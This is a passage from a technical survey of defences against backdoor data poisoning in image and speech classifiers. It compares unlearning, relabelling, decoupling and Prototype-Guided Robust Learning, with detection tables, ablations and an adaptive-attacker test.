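Unlearning and relabelling both push a model away from a suspect label, but with different strength. If a two-class model gives the suspect label a probability $p$, unlearning with a weight of −1 produces a slope of $1-p$ on the logit, while relabelling produces a slope of $p$. When the model has fully learned the backdoor and $p = 0.99$, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99, so unlearning starts very slowly. At $p = 0.1$ they are 0.9 and 0.1. As $p$ falls, relabelling weakens, whereas unlearning strengthens and has no natural end point.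 With many classes, unlearning has the advantage that the defender does not need to know the correct one.

The decoupling-based defence discards suspect labels instead. It first trains the network's features for 1,000 epochs without labels, so the network cannot learn a link between the trigger and the target class. It then trains only the last layer with labels. Finally, it fine-tunes the whole network by semi-supervised learning, treating suspect samples as unlabelled, much as DivideMix does.

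This defence works poorly if the attacker leaves the labels alone and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Those labels are correct, so dropping them removes no false information, and the model can still learn the trigger while training without labels. Against one such attack, Guo and colleagues measured an attack success rate above 89% despite the defence.

### Prototype-Guided Robust Learning

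Guo and colleagues tested eight existing defences and found that each one failed against at least one type of attack. Four of them, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, assume that networks learn poisoned samples first. This assumption fails when there are few poisoned samples or when the attacker adds cover samples, which contain the trigger but have correct labels. Cover samples contradict the poisoned samples, so the network learns the backdoor more slowly.

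The other four defences, including the decoupling-based one, have different weaknesses. Of the remaining three, one assumes that rotating or cropping an image disrupts the trigger, but some triggers survive. Another detected the attacks almost perfectly with 2,000 trusted images but lost accuracy with 100. The third combines the poison-first assumption with semi-supervised learning and has the weaknesses of both.

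The Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL) method needs ten trusted images per class. It trains on these images alone for five epochs, then evaluates the training samples in two ways.

The first part of PGRL checks labels. For each class, it averages the features of the trusted images to get a prototype, then gives every training image the pseudo-label of a nearby prototype. PGRL uses an image in the training step only if its pseudo-label matches its observed label. A wrong pseudo-label can therefore exclude an image but does not create a false example, which avoids the harm that Kim and colleagues warn about.

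Early in training, nearly all images may be closest to the same prototype. PGRL therefore spreads the pseudo-labels in each batch roughly evenly across the classes. Without this constraint, accuracy fell from 92% to 16%, and the attack success rate rose from 1% to 99%.

The second part sets weights. For every image, PGRL computes a value $q$ that is high if its features are close to those of a trusted image with the same label. The weight is

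$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & q > \tau \\[2pt] 2\,\dfrac{q-q_{\min}}{\tau-q_{\min}}-1 & q \le \tau, \end{cases}$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the lowest value in the training set. Guo and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that 90% of the images have a weight of 1. The others get weights between 1 and −1, and PGRL unlearns those with negative weights. To keep unlearning from going on forever, it ignores such an image once the network no longer predicts its label. It updates the weights every five epochs and averages them with the old ones.

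The table shows the percentage of poisoned images each method detected, then the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged. "Patch" is a visible pattern with changed labels. "Blend" mixes a trigger into the whole image, changes labels and adds cover samples. "Frequency" is a faint high-frequency pattern with unchanged labels. The percentages in the headings are the share of training images that were poisoned.

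| Defence | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Blend, 5% | Blend, 0.3% | Frequency, 5% | Frequency, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 95 / 1 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| Decoupling-based | 99 / 47 | 100 / 49 | 97 / 47 | 100 / 50 | 30 / 51 | 64 / 49 |
| PGRL, label check only | 1 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 98 / 2 | 95 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| PGRL, weights only | 98 / 2 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 91 / 2 | 97 / 2 |
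| PGRL, both | 99 / 2 | 100 / 3 | 96 / 3 | 86 / 2 | 93 / 3 | 93 / 3 |

The label check fails against the patch because the network learns the trigger early and then places images with the trigger near the target class's prototype. The pseudo-label therefore matches the attacker's label, much as it matched undetected human errors in Fan and Li's experiments. The check also misses the frequency attack, because that attack's labels are correct. The check works against the blend because the cover samples delay the backdoor long enough for the network to learn the true classes.

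The weights failed only against the blend at a 0.3% poisoning rate, where the attack success rate was above 82%. Cover samples bring the features of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones, and with so few poisoned images the remaining difference is too small to detect. Cover samples therefore hurt the weights but help the label check, so the two parts work well together. With both, accuracy was above 91% and the attack success rate was below 2% in all six settings.

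PGRL also kept the attack success rate at 2% or less against four other attacks, one of which used an ultrasonic trigger in speech recordings. On a larger set of 540,000 photographs from ImageNet, it lowered the success rate from 97% to 1%, and accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. Training took 17.1 hours instead of 15.6.

Negative weights make false alarms more harmful, because the network unlearns correct examples instead of ignoring them. With one trusted image per class instead of ten, PGRL still detected 99% of poisoned images in the 5% patch attack, but it flagged 7% of the clean ones and accuracy fell to 87%. When Guo and colleagues checked each image's label with only one altered copy, instead of a vote among six, false alarms rose to 31% and accuracy fell to 67%. They argue that negative weights remove a backdoor more effectively than zero weights, but they did not compare the two in their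 ablation tests.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In the main tests of PGRL, the attacker did not know the defence. Guo and colleagues also tried to break it with full knowledge of the algorithm, the training data and the network's design. They first left the labels unchanged, which defeats the label check, and added cover samples, which can defeat the weights. But the cover samples made the trigger so hard to learn that the attack success rate was only 2%.

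They then optimised a trigger against the defence. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 66% of the time against PGRL and 71% against plain training. With clean training data, the same trigger still succeeded 64% and 63% of the time, respectively, so poisoning added only two points against PGRL and eight against plain training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the trigger acts mainly as an adversarial example, an input altered to mislead a model that has already been trained. Weighting or relabelling the training data cannot remove an effect that occurs without poisoned data.

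This is only weak evidence that PGRL can withstand an informed attacker. The same researchers designed both the defence and the attack, and a different attack might make better use of the poisoned samples. Unlike the filter for means, PGRL has no proven limit on what such an attacker could achieve.

PGRL also depends on its trusted images being clean. Koh and colleagues warn that defences with a trusted set are especially vulnerable if an attacker gets samples into it, for example ones that look correctly labelled to the people checking them. In PGRL, ten images define each class's prototype, so one bad image would make up a tenth of it.
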